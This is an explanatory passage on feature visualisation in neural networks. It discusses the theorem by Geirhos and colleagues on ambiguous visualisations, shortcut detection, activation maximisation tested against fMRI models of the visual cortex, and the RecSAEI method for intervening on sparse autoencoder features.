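Suppose two units, A and B, each take an input x between 0 and 1. A's activation stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1, while B's rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. For both units, a search can return x = 0 as the minimum, with activation 0, and x = 1 as the maximum, with activation 1. An observer who sees only these results has to make the same prediction for both units at x = 0.5. A's activation there is 0 and B's is 1, so the prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The observer can't tell whether the activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum. Giving the flat parts a slight slope would make the two extreme points unique but barely change the result.

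The theorem covers neural networks in general and much simpler functions, such as those that only rise or only fall. Even a linear unit with several inputs can be ambiguous, because when pixels are limited to values between 0 and 1, the image that activates the unit most reveals only the sign of each weight. Regularising the search can make the image reflect the sizes of the weights too, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this could make predictions reliable for linear units.

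Knowing a limit on how fast the activation can change also helps the observer. In the example, A and B have a slope of 2 where they rise. If the slope could never exceed 1, the only function that goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 would be a straight line, and the visualisation would determine it completely.

The theorem is limited as a statement about real networks because it concerns the largest error over all possible inputs. Someone could use a visualisation to predict the response to every photograph and still fail on some image of static. The version for trained networks also allows any training data, and the proof uses inputs drawn uniformly from all possible images, almost none of which look like photographs.

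Geirhos and colleagues say that their result also applies to explanations based on the most strongly activating photographs. But people who saw such photographs in Borowski and colleagues' experiment were right about 92% of the time, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful predictions in practice. Geirhos and colleagues agree that an observer may happen to interpret a particular unit correctly, but argue that another unit could have the same visualisation and behave differently, and the observer can't know in advance which one they are looking at. The theorem's main practical lesson is that a visualisation alone can't confirm that an interpretation is right, though experiments can measure how often people's interpretations are right for typical units.

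If the theory is right, simpler units should be easier to understand from a visualisation, and this prediction has some preliminary support. Geirhos and colleagues compared 84 GoogLeNet units using existing data on how well people could interpret each one. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less during the first few steps of the search (the correlation between interpretability and the change in angle was −0.36). The researchers found no relationship between interpretability and a second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line.

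### Visualisations as a source of hypotheses

One could reply to these results that a visualisation only needs to suggest what a unit might do, and other methods can then test the suggestion. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations this way, to explore rather than confirm, and combining them with other evidence. *Feature Visualization* took this approach with the fur-texture unit described earlier.

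This reply lowers the standard that visualisations have to meet, but they still need to suggest things that photographs would not, and some do. For example, the generator-based search described earlier found that a unit known to detect faces also responds to the windows of a house. A person browsing the photographs that activate the unit most might see only faces.

Visualisations may also reveal shortcuts, which are patterns a network uses because they happen to accompany a class in the training data. Görgün and colleagues used an attribution method to find the three channels in a late layer that contributed most to the class "pineapple". The visualisations suggested that these channels detect groups of fruit, and many training photographs of pineapples do show them among other fruit. The network may therefore be using the other fruit as a shortcut, but the visualisations alone don't establish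 this. One could test it directly by adding other fruit to a photograph of a single pineapple, or removing the other fruit from a photograph of a group, and measuring the change in the score for "pineapple".

Researchers can judge a visualisation more easily if they planted the property it should show. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues came close to such a test when they trained networks on scrambled, recoloured and blurred photographs, and the visualisations showed the planted properties. But those changes affected the whole image. A small planted cue, such as a logo in the corner of every photograph of one class, would be a harder test and more like the shortcuts that a developer needs to find.

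### Images optimised for the visual cortex

Neuroscientists can test visualisations on a system other than the network that produced them. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, did this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow and oxygen that accompany brain activity. They had recordings of people's brain responses to film clips, and they ran the same clips through Inception V3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, to extract about 78,000 activation values per frame. They then used linear regression to predict the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, from these values.

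The regression acts as an extra layer on top of the network, so ordinary activation maximisation can search for an image with a high predicted response. Shinkle and Lescroart used Fourier coordinates and random transformations, as in *Feature Visualization*. Images for voxels in an early visual area had strong contrast in the part of the picture those voxels were expected to respond to. Images for voxels in face-selective regions contained eyes and mouths.

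They then made images for five entire brain regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded more strongly to the images made for them than to images made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person, but only in the fusiform face area (FFA) for the other.

In another experiment, four people viewed images optimised for the average predicted response of four other people. Three of the five brain regions responded significantly more to the images optimised for them: the fusiform face area (FFA), a region selective for bodies, and an early visual area.

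These results show that activation maximisation can find patterns that produce responses in the real brain, not only in the model of it. We would not expect an image that exploited only a quirk of Inception V3 to activate the intended region. However, the experiments compared the images only with images for other regions. A photograph of a face might activate the FFA just as well, so the results don't show that optimisation isolates the cause of the response better than photographs do.

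*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the same kind of search to another model of brain responses. For the FFA, every run produced face-like images, but the image with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like. The paper therefore recommends choosing examples by inspection instead of by activation. That works for the FFA because neuroscientists already know it responds to faces. For a unit whose function is unknown, choosing the image that makes most sense could confirm what the researcher expected. The paper also warns that optimised images are extremes that may reflect adversarial patterns in the model.

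### Changing a feature and reconstructing the image

Causes are also hard to tell from correlates with sparse autoencoder features, because two features can respond to the same places in the same photographs. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that responds to birds with pale tail feathers. Judging from photographs alone, it could represent the tail's colour, pose or prominence, or the fact that the bird is flying.

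Their method, RecSAEI, changes the feature and shows the result as a picture. A vision transformer represents each patch of a photograph as a list of numbers h. If z is the activation of the feature in that patch and w is the direction that the autoencoder associates with it, the method replaces h with

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw.

Setting γ = 1 changes nothing, γ = 0 removes the feature's contribution, and γ = 2 doubles it. The method changes only the patches where the feature is most active. The transformer then processes the altered patches, and a separately trained decoder turns the output into an image. For the bird feature, raising the activation made the tail whiter, which suggests that the feature represents colour rather than pose or flight.

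To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues chose 1,000 features for each combination of four datasets and two vision models, and five pairs of new photographs per feature. The photographs in a pair were similar overall but activated the feature very differently. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, saw different kinds of evidence about the feature and had to choose the photograph with the higher activation. These are the results for DINOv3 on two of the datasets:

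| Evidence shown | Bird species (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text description of the feature | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongly activating photographs and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| Both kinds of photograph and reconstructions | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding reconstructions to both kinds of photograph improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Adding weakly activating photographs to strongly activating ones improved it in all eight, usually by much more (1.7 to 6.9 points). Borowski and colleagues also found that people tended to do better when they also saw weakly activating examples. Showing what a feature does not respond to is therefore a simpler way to remove much of the ambiguity in a set of top photographs.

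The test measures how well an AI model can predict a feature's activation on natural photographs, not how well people understand the feature or whether the feature affects the network's decisions. The occlusion study covered part of a photograph to find which parts of the input cause a response. RecSAEI instead changes the response and shows what the decoder draws as a result. The decoder learned from photographs, so it may add details that usually accompany the feature.

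Control over the feature is also imperfect. Gu and colleagues found that their interventions moved the feature in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time for features of single patches. The figure was 87.0% for features of the whole image, which they changed by adjusting many patch features together. A reconstruction is therefore more convincing if someone feeds it back into the network and confirms that the feature changed as intended.
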